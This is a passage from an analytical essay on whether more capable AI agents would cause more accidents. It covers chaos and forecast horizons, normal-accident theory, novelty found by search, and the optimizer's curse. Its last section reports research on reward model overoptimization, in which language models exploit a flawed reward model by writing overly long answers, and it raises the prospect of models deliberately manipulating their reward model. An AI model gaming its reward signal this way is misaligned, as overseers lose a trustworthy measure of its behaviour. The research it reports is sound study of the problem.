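The distinction suggests that creating a superintelligence could be worth a considerable risk. If doing so carried a 5% chance of disaster but cut the yearly risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, humanity's chance of surviving the century would rise from about 90% to about 94%. Bostrom also thinks the order in which technologies arrive matters. If superintelligence and advanced synthetic biology each carry a 10% step risk, the combined risk is 19% when synthetic biology comes first, but only slightly above 10% when superintelligence comes first and makes synthetic biology almost safe.

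Most of this argument doesn't bear on H, which counts only the harm from the agent's own unforeseen effects. A superintelligence that deflected an asteroid would do a great deal of good, but its own experiments would be no safer. The part about new technology does bear on H. If people were going to develop synthetic biology anyway, a more careful agent doing it in their place would lower p and leave N, q and D unchanged. But the agent would probably also develop things people would never have attempted. And if several superintelligences were competing, a careful one could do little about the risks the others took.

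Nielsen expects ASI to discover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have, or faster still. He doubts that defences will keep up, because they often need whole societies to coordinate. Speed also matters for accidents, because step risk builds up year after year for an agent that keeps taking new steps, much as a state risk does. If people take one such step a year and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, the risk over a century is about 1%. A superintelligence that made each step ten times safer but took a hundred a year would raise the risk to nearly 10%. To bring it back to 1%, the superintelligence would have to make each step a hundred times safer than people do, or take fewer steps.

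## Whether foresight can grow as fast as the reach of action

Whether a superintelligence can make its new steps safer as fast as it increases their number depends partly on how much extra effort improves its foresight. In some systems, each additional day of forecast multiplies the effort required by the same factor, so even a large increase in effort extends the forecast only a little.

### How far precision can see

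A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by e₀, then after a time t the forecast is off by about

e(t) = e₀ × exp(λt)

where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) is the rate at which errors grow. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

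T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/e₀)

*Predictability*, a physics review by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that the forecast horizon depends mainly on λ, the rate at which errors grow, and only very weakly on the initial error e₀. A clever forecaster can reduce e₀ but can't change λ just by thinking harder.

If the error doubles every two days, its growth rate λ is about 0.35 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast horizon by ln(1,000)/0.35, or about 20 days. A millionfold gain in precision extends it by about 40 days. If effort is proportional to precision, foresight in such a system grows with the logarithm of effort.

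Real weather seems to be in the same range. According to *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), useful forecasts for the middle latitudes currently reach about 10 days ahead, and cutting the initial error tenfold would extend that to about 15. If a tenfold cut adds five days, the error doubles about every day and a half.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power would be limited in what it could predict, because it would still have to obey the laws of physics. Its instruments would have finite precision, heat and quantum effects would add noise at small scales, and it should trust its theories only where someone has tested them. Chaos amplifies these small uncertainties until they matter. Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour may be unpredictable even to this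 agent, since single neurons can behave chaotically, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of that chaos affects the brain as a whole.

Foresight that grows logarithmically with resources can still improve steadily if those resources grow exponentially. In a footnote, Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved at a roughly steady rate, and guess that this is because computing power grew exponentially while the problem got exponentially harder. In the two-day example, an AI whose resources grew tenfold every year might similarly add six or seven days to its horizon each year. But if its reach grew in proportion to its resources, it would also be acting on ten times as much of the world each year.

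### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the ceiling for a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. A ball that arrives slightly off its expected line hits the curved edge where the surface has a slightly different tilt, and the reflection doubles that difference in angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its position error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, therefore becomes, after 12 bounces,

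5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width wouldn't help much, because quantum mechanics would then make its velocity less certain. By the same formula, a player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could no longer predict its path after three or four bounces. Improving that precision a millionfold, to the width of an atom, would add eight or nine more bounces.

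AI Impacts, the research group that published both pieces, contrasts pinball with tic-tac-toe and chess. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so extra intelligence doesn't help. It helps a great deal in chess, where computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. No one can plan a pinball shot several bounces ahead.

### Where the formula misleads

Some systems may be even less predictable than the formula implies. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that certain fluids with motion on many scales cannot be predicted beyond a fixed time, no matter how much measurements improve. The physicist Tim Palmer discusses this proposal in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, so each refinement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first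 refinement added eight days, the second four, the third two and so on, the total gain would never reach 16 days. Palmer acknowledges in a reply to critics, *Butterfly effects* (2024), that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved such a limit for real fluids.

Other results look more hopeful. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the best starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model, by repeatedly running a forecast, comparing it with the actual weather, and adjusting the starting conditions to shrink the error. The resulting forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the method needs the outcome to find the starting conditions, so it can't yet forecast next month's weather. The same starting conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less. They cut its error by 21% at best, against 86% for GraphCast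 at ten days, which suggests that part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes.

There is another reason to doubt that such models can reveal the atmosphere's limits. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that tiny errors grow far too slowly in AI weather models. They trace this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without learning how quickly they amplify errors, and this seems to be a large part of why the forecasts are so good. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the hourly version, which captures more of the fast motion, does so for only 2.0 days. Taking 24 times as many steps also gives mistakes more chances to build up. In a simple mathematical system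 where the researchers could supply complete data, models trained on all of it forecast the large-scale motion about seven times worse than those trained on only part of it.

An agent can sometimes predict further ahead with a less detailed model. But AI weather models are poor at predicting extremes that have no precedent in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the missing detail is partly to blame. If it is, a model could forecast ordinary days very well and still miss the extremes most likely to cause a catastrophe.

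Many averages also remain predictable in chaotic systems. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular day next spring, but old records give a fair idea of how many wet days to expect, which is enough to size a reservoir. Heninger and Johnson accept this for fairly simple chaotic systems. In more complicated ones, the averages themselves may drift unpredictably, or the system may settle into quite different patterns depending on how it starts. A river with a new bacterium could easily be such a system, and records from before the release would be a poor guide to the pattern that follows.

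### Actions that affect one another

An agent that attempts more interventions has more combinations of them to predict. Among n interventions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 interventions have 45 pairs and 100 have 4,950. If an agent can check all 45 pairs, and its checking capacity then grows tenfold along with its interventions, it can check only 450 of the 4,950 pairs, or 9%. If one pair in a thousand is dangerous, the expected number of dangerous pairs rises from 0.045 to about five. Some harms require three interventions together, and 100 interventions have 161,700 triples. In the harm accounting, p can therefore rise with N even if the agent understands each single action as well as before.

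These counts are a worst case, because most interventions don't interact. If each one interacts with only five others, 10 interventions have 25 interacting pairs and 100 have 250, so the agent's checking would keep up. Engineers often limit interactions by building machines and software from modules with few connections between them. An agent that understands the mechanisms also doesn't have to test every pair separately. But an intervention can interact with anything already in the world, as well as with the agent's other projects. The wheat system's bacterium, for example, got its dangerous gene from a native species that wasn't part of the plan.

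In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow based his theory of accidents on how a system's parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving no slack to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom spread fast, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Nuclear power plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that such systems will occasionally have a serious accident however well people run them, because small failures will combine in a way nobody planned for and spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

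Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought it had closed because a light had gone out in the control room, but the light only showed whether the valve was being sent an electrical signal. Other instruments suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow did not see adding more safety devices as a simple remedy, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He also saw a conflict in how to run such plants, because tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

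Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful after studying organisations that run hazardous systems with very few accidents. On US Navy aircraft carriers, they found that crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. In a crisis, whoever knew most about the problem could take charge, whatever their rank. The same crew could therefore be centralised in routine work and decentralised in an emergency, which partly resolves Perrow's conflict.

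A low accident rate does not refute Perrow, though, because he only claimed that accidents would happen eventually. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found a long series of near accidents behind an excellent public record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off.

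Carrier crews are good at landing aircraft partly because they have done it many thousands of times. Their methods make accidents rarer under conditions they have already tested, but would probably help less with releasing something into a river for the first time. Unlike any crew, an AI could read every instrument at once and respond in milliseconds, which would in effect loosen the coupling between the system's parts. But people might then use it to run systems too fast and complex for any crew, and lose some of the safety they had gained.

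### Plans that need only short forecasts

Good pinball players get around the 12-bounce limit by repeatedly catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, so it spends little time among the disks. Heninger describes this technique as a sign that skill stops helping once the ball's motion becomes chaotic. Several readers of his essay argued instead that the calculation doesn't limit a player's score, because scoring doesn't require predicting the bounces. More generally, a good planner picks plans that don't depend on impossible predictions. For example, a farmer with a barn and an irrigation pump can get through most summers without a long-range weather forecast.

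*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes a related objection to the argument from chaos. If planning required accurate predictions of every chaotic system, people couldn't plan either. Anyone who argues that chaos would let a superintelligence do little more than people can has to show that people have already found most of the world's predictable structure, and that nothing could avoid or control the remaining chaos. Control can be surprisingly simple. For example, a double pendulum can swing chaotically when left alone, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

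Most control works by feedback, in which the agent measures a result, corrects the error, and measures again. It then has to predict only as far as its next correction. If d is the delay before a correction takes effect, and C is the largest error the agent can still correct, feedback works as long as

d < (1/λ) × ln(C/e₀)

The right-hand side is the prediction horizon again, with C in place of Δ. The agent's delay has to be shorter than this horizon, but its plan can be any length. If errors double every two days, a year without correction would multiply an error by about 10⁵⁵, and no conceivable measurement is precise enough to offset that. If the agent makes corrections every day, each error grows by only about 41% between corrections.

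Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, ask how much long forecasts are worth to someone who can keep adjusting. In their model, which they set out in a 2018 draft, a decision-maker tries to keep a quantity X close to a target θ that moves over time. In each period she pays

½(X_new − θ)² + ½α(X_new − X_old)²

The first term is the loss from missing the target. The second is the loss from changing course, which makes one large change worse than several small ones. The decision-maker gets new forecasts in every period. Millner and Heyen find that accurate short-run forecasts can be much more valuable than accurate long-run ones, even when the loss from changing course is large and the distant future is very uncertain. A summary from the American Economic Association contrasts this with farmers choosing a crop, who need the long-run forecast because they have one chance to get it right.

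The model leaves out most of what makes an accidental catastrophe possible. It assumes that the target moves independently of what the decision-maker does, that she always sees how far off she was, and that she can always recover from a mistake by accepting some loss.

### When correction fails

An agent can't correct an error that outgrows its ability to fix it before it responds. Suppose errors double every two days, and the largest error the agent can fix is a thousand times the smallest it can detect. The agent then has about 20 days to act after an error becomes detectable. If its laboratory results take 30 days, the correction comes too late. Halving the smallest detectable error adds only two days, so gaining the missing ten days requires detecting errors 32 times smaller.

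An agent cannot correct an irreversible action, so it has to foresee the important effects before it acts. It therefore needs the long forecast after all, like the farmer choosing a crop, but with more at stake.

Feedback also can't correct an effect that nobody measures. The wheat system could have adjusted its yields every hour for ten years without doing anything about the nitrogen in the river. This weakens the readers' reply to Heninger as an argument about accidents, because the reply shows only that chaos need not stop a capable agent from getting what it wants. A plan that reaches its goal whatever the weather does can still have side effects that depend on the weather, and the agent may be unable to foresee them.

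The negligible-accident view is therefore most convincing for systems like a greenhouse or an aircraft in flight, where important effects quickly show up on instruments that someone is already reading, and the operator can usually reverse them. There the logarithmic horizon hardly matters, and faster sensors and reactions can keep lowering p. The relocation view is most convincing for things that spread or persist by themselves and come into contact with much that nobody is monitoring, such as released organisms and long-lived chemicals. Greater reach tends to move an agent towards systems of the second kind. A farmer can plough up one bad field and replant it with seed from the next, but a fault that has spread through a whole river basin leaves no healthy part to restore it from. To keep the advantages of feedback, the agent would have to get better at detecting and undoing damage before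 it scaled up.

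## Whether stronger search finds more unprecedented strategies

An agent can leave the tested regime by doing a familiar thing on a larger scale, as the wheat system did, or by doing something nobody has done before. If better search mostly led agents to well-known methods, the share of their actions outside the tested regime (q) would stay fairly low, and many of their accidents would be of kinds people already know how to avoid. So the relocation view is much stronger if capable agents keep finding new things to do.

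### Why a larger search might turn up new things

Suppose people know 100 ways to raise the yield of a wheat field. A system that considers 100 options might consider only those, but one that considers 10,000 has to include 9,900 others. Most new ideas are useless, so suppose only one in a hundred works, and those that work are, as a group, as good as the known methods. The system then has 99 new methods and 100 old ones to choose from, and the best is new about half the time. If it considers a million options, it has about 10,000 new methods and the same 100 old ones, and the best is new 99% of the time.

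This calculation assumes that some good methods remain undiscovered and that the system can find them. It fails for tic-tac-toe, where people already know perfect play, and for a system that can only propose variations on what it has read.

A more capable agent may also know about causes that its observers don't. Yudkowsky calls this strong cognitive uncontainability, which Arbital defines as using facts the observers lack to form strategies they could not recognise in advance as successful. In his version of the air-conditioner comparison, a person from the 10th century guesses how people in the 20th century cool their houses. The person might suggest building somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. He would not suggest an air conditioner, or see why its blueprint would work, because he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature or that electricity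 can drive a compressor.

People in every past century missed causes that later generations used, so we have probably missed some too. How much we have missed varies by field. We understand chemistry well enough that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. We understand human psychology much less well, and people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another.

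### Moves, chips and detectors

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that one commentator took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human would play it about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Nielsen asks readers to imagine insights like move 37 occurring constantly, in many fields at once.

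Engineers have since used search to design hardware. Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues designed chips for wireless communication with a neural network and an evolutionary algorithm, which generates variations on a design and tests each one. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* reports that they built a handful of the designs and that these worked. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reports that the search took hours instead of the weeks human designers would have needed, and that it used an approach they would have been very unlikely to take. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta, said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

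Physicists got further in explaining AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny ripples in space. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) presents 50 layouts that outperform existing designs in simulation. The researchers worked out how the layouts functioned by removing parts that contributed little. They say some of the layouts used ideas no human had explored. Experts can therefore come to understand a strange design, at least when they have time to analyze it.

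### Open problems in mathematics

The best-controlled evidence comes from mathematics. An online catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős had 652 still open in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses 68 of them, chosen for importance and difficulty by Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the catalogue. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

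Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. It also failed 172 times on 56 of the other problems. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the problems as solved, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That count includes solutions by anyone, on any budget, so it can't be compared with Astra's two.

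At least two of Astra's five answers contradicted what Erdős expected. One concerned sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Erdős, who first worked on this problem in 1931, believed that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be below any given fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

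Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, are cautious about how new the ideas are. They note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everyone had missed. They also compared cases where Astra solved the same problem more than once. On a first look, its six solutions to one problem used three different arguments, and its four solutions to another also used three, but its two disproofs of Erdős's conjecture about sums were essentially the same.

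People chose all 68 questions, so Adamczewski and Bloom's test doesn't measure the ability to find the right question, which they note is often the harder part of research. A comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* suggests how much the choice of question matters. After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, Sol and Fable, which had been available earlier, also proved one of them. An agent that picks its own projects would need to be good at finding questions as well as answering them.

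### Do language models all give the same answers?

Other studies suggest that AI systems are less inventive than these results imply. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

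Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But nobody has collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know whether people would also give similar answers, such as writing about rivers.

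In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 80.5% of 750 answers used the river. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. An agent that searches can generate thousands of answers and keep the best, so the uncommon answers may matter more than the typical one.

### Does training add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this gives language models new ways of solving problems or only makes them use their existing ones more reliably. They let each model try a problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded. If a model has a chance s of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success is

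1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises that chance to 50% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. On a single try, the trained model is far better, with an average success rate of 25% against 2%. With 256 tries at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries before RL training than after it. Yue's team checked some solutions to the hardest problems by hand, and most contained valid reasoning, so lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) suggests that the pattern arises because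 RL favors problems a model already solves often and neglects those it rarely solves. In *MATH-Beyond* (2025), three RL-trained models solved fewer than 10% of the problems that their starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 tries.

RL can do more when training rewards partial progress. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted puzzles from a 2010 computer game and wrote them in a programming syntax they had invented, so no model could have seen it before. Their starting model solved none of one family of puzzles in 128 tries. They first rewarded it for each test its program passed, then only for complete solutions. For about 450 training steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then quickly learned to solve all of them. In further experiments, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but did badly when a task needed an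 unconventional approach.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), a study of a trillion-parameter model, partly reconciles these results. The share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 tries rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single try kept rising. The researchers conclude that RL cannot invent a technique that was missing from the model's original training data. That conclusion seems too strong, because the plateau comes from one training run, and Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve puzzles it had never come close to solving.

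For accidents, though, it may not matter much whether the ability is new to the model. Suppose that before training, a model would propose a particular bacterium once in 10,000 tries, and nobody ran it that often. After training, it proposes the bacterium every time. In Yue and colleagues' terms, the training only made the model more reliable at something it could already do, but someone may now release a bacterium that has never existed.

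### Agreement on something new

Strong game programs often play alike. Organisers of computer chess tournaments usually choose the opening moves, partly because the best programs would otherwise repeat similar lines and draw. Yet the moves that strong programs share can be new to people. Go programs converged on invading the corner very early in the game, which teachers had long warned students against, and many professionals now play that way.

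Convergence between AI systems is only partial evidence against the relocation view. It means fewer different experiments, but it also makes accidents less independent and more damaging when they happen. If the systems of twenty seed companies all recommend the same new bacterium, any fault they have all missed will reach twenty river basins.

Chess also has fixed rules, so a good enough search eventually runs out of improvements. Outside games, each new tool adds options. A method for editing genes, for example, makes possible many organisms that no earlier search could have considered.

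### New to whom?

Something can be new to onlookers without being new to the agent. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It had actually found already published solutions that were missing from Bloom's catalogue.

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol contains an example of each kind. Move 37 was new to the people watching, but AlphaGo had played a huge number of games against itself and could judge the resulting position well. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had rated very unlikely. AlphaGo replied badly and kept estimating that it was ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo's estimate only dropped around move 87.

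A new strategy casts doubt on an agent's foresight only if it is new to the agent. The detector layouts were new to everyone, but they relied on known laws of optics, and a simulator could predict how each layout would perform. The physicists think their method would work in other fields that have a huge number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a clear objective. An agent with an unreliable model of the world can still run the search, but it will favour designs whose value the model overestimates.

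An agent can also understand one effect of a new design and not another, as refrigerator makers did with CFCs. It is more likely to foresee the effect it wants, because that effect is why it chose the design.

### Where new things are hard to check

Few new things are as safe as a mathematical proof. Lean can check it completely, although SiliconANGLE points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that Astra's proofs are correct, even though nobody fully understands them yet. A wrong proof would do little harm by itself. One of the results OpenAI announced in August bears on a family of encryption methods, so a proof can have practical consequences, but only if someone decides to act on it.

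New chips are harder to check than proofs, but engineers can measure a few before they make millions, and a faulty chip doesn't reproduce. New software is riskier because it can reach millions of machines in a day and interact with programs its author has never seen, though the author can usually release a fix just as fast.

New organisms can be both unprecedented and hard to test. A greenhouse trial can't reproduce all the species and weather that a released bacterium would meet over decades, and a larger trial may itself release the bacterium. Nielsen's example is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would all be mirror images of the normal ones. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise these bacteria and that they could cause mass extinction. No open-air experiment could safely settle whether this is true. But the case also gives some support to the negligible-accident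 view, because several scientists who had been working towards mirror life saw the danger and publicly gave up the work.

New institutions are also hard to test. Suppose an AI system designs a way of lending that lets more people buy homes, and a trial in one town goes well. The trial is too small to affect national house prices, but adopting the scheme everywhere could push them up and leave millions of people with debts they can't repay. The effect might take ten years to appear, and by then ending the scheme could also do a lot of damage. Long-lived chemicals and schemes to cool the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere are hard to test for similar reasons.

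People have probably explored some areas less thoroughly than chess or circuit design because each trial is slow, expensive or dangerous. An agent that searches mainly by simulation doesn't have to wait for these trials, so it may find the largest number of untried options in the areas where they are hardest to test.

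## Why optimisation favours actions whose value the agent has overestimated

An agent choosing among thousands of untried options has to rank them by its own estimates. Even if those estimates are right on average, the agent has probably overrated the option it ranks highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, the formal comparison of options by estimated value.

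### The luckiest error wins

Suppose the wheat system is comparing bacteria that are in fact all equally good. It gives each one a score from a trial, and each score is off by a random amount that averages zero and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high. But the system recommends the bacterium with the highest score, and since they are all equally good, that is simply the one with the luckiest error. Smith and Winkler's example has three options, and the best-looking one disappoints by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With more options, the disappointment grows:

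| Options compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

For a large number of options n, the overestimate is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations. It grows slowly with n, but more search alone never reduces it.

When the options differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. In a 2007 correction to their simulation results, Smith and Winkler confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart. If the bacteria's true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the winner's lead is real. The best-looking of 1,000 then seems 4.6 units better than average but is only 2.3 better, while the best-looking of a million seems 6.9 better but is only 3.4 better. The larger search therefore gave the system a better bacterium, but the system also overestimated its value by more.

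So the curse alone doesn't explain catastrophes, but it becomes dangerous when the agent overrates an option because it has missed a harm. Suppose one bacterium in 1,000 swaps genes very readily with other species. This helps it adapt to each test field, which adds 3 standard deviations to its score, but the system doesn't know that such a bacterium is dangerous in a river. If the system picks the highest-scoring of 10 bacteria, it has about a 0.9% chance of picking a dangerous one. With 1,000 to choose from, the chance is about one in three, and with a million it is over 99%.

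The share of dangerous bacteria was the same each time, but the system attempts whatever it rates highest. Stronger search can therefore raise p in the harm accounting even if the agent's model hasn't got worse.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard cure is to move every estimate towards what the agent expected before it saw the score. If bacteria of this kind have an average value of m and a variance of τ², and the trial errors have a variance of σ², the adjusted estimate for a score of x is

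m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Smith and Winkler call such methods "disciplined skepticism". If the errors are small compared with the real differences, the agent keeps most of the score. If all the options are equally good, τ² is zero and the agent ignores the scores. When m, τ² and σ² are right, the adjusted estimate is right on average even for the option the agent chooses, because the formula allows for the luck in high scores. An agent that was efficient in Arbital's sense would have to make some adjustment like this, or people could predict that its favourite option would turn out worse than it estimated.

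The adjustment can also change which option wins. Let m be 0 and τ be 1. A familiar fertiliser scores 2, with a typical error of 0.5, so its adjusted value is 1.6. An untried bacterium scores 4, with a typical error of 2, so its adjusted value is only 0.8, and the system picks the fertiliser. But if the system wrongly treats the two scores as equally reliable, it adjusts the bacterium's 4 to 3.2, picks the bacterium and overrates it fourfold.

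The agent needs a way to estimate these error sizes. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Smith and Winkler's paper, recalls an article that reached much the same result a year after them. That article and Smith and Winkler's paper both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and the spread from the options themselves. A seed company that has tested hundreds of bacteria in fields can measure how much they differ and how far trial scores are from later yields. It can't do that for rivers if it has never released anything into one. The correction is therefore least reliable outside the conditions the agent has tested, where the errors are also likely to be largest.

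Testing the highest-scoring option a second time helps too. The second trial has a new random error, so selection hasn't inflated its score, and the agent has to repeat only one trial instead of a million. But a second field trial would still leave out any effect on the river, as the first did.

### Training against a flawed judge

AI systems that learn from a fixed set of records face the same problem. Suppose farm records cover fields that received up to 100 kg of fertiliser per hectare, and yields rose steadily with the amount used. A model that extends the trend predicts an enormous yield at 500 kg, so the agent recommends 500 kg, which would damage the crop. The records can't correct the mistake because no farmer in them used that much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that an agent relying on its best-fitting estimates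 can fail where one relying on pessimistic estimates succeeds, provided the data cover enough of the options.

Researchers have measured the effect most carefully in language models. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when this training goes too far in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models to score well with the smaller ones.

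The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. Let d be the distance between the optimised model's answers and the original model's (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, the gold score improved by

R = d(α − βd)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how fast the reward model's mistakes reduce them. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance no improvement is left. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

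Normally distributed errors alone could not cause the fall, because part of each gain in the reward model's score would still be real. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen language models learn to write overly long answers.

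Larger reward models were less prone to this, with β falling smoothly as they grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The size of the language model mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the reward model overrated its answers by almost the same amount. This suggests that a more capable agent need not exploit a flawed model any faster. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and warned that the pattern might not hold once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

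*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) suggests that the effect is not limited to the setup Gao and colleagues used. It finds that the formula they fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β ln d), also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Smaller models in those experiments relied more on simple features such as length.

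Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the true values of the possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average improvement cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the square of the distance d, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a request (not the p of the harm accounting). The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. For an agent that picks the best of n answers, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of answers worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Searching further adds nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

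A test of this theory used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as predicted, although for the smallest reward model the plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Extra data therefore helps only a little. In the formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million raises the limit by only about a quarter. But the theory assumes that learning the value of one answer reveals nothing about any other, so an agent that understood why some answers were better could do more with the same data.

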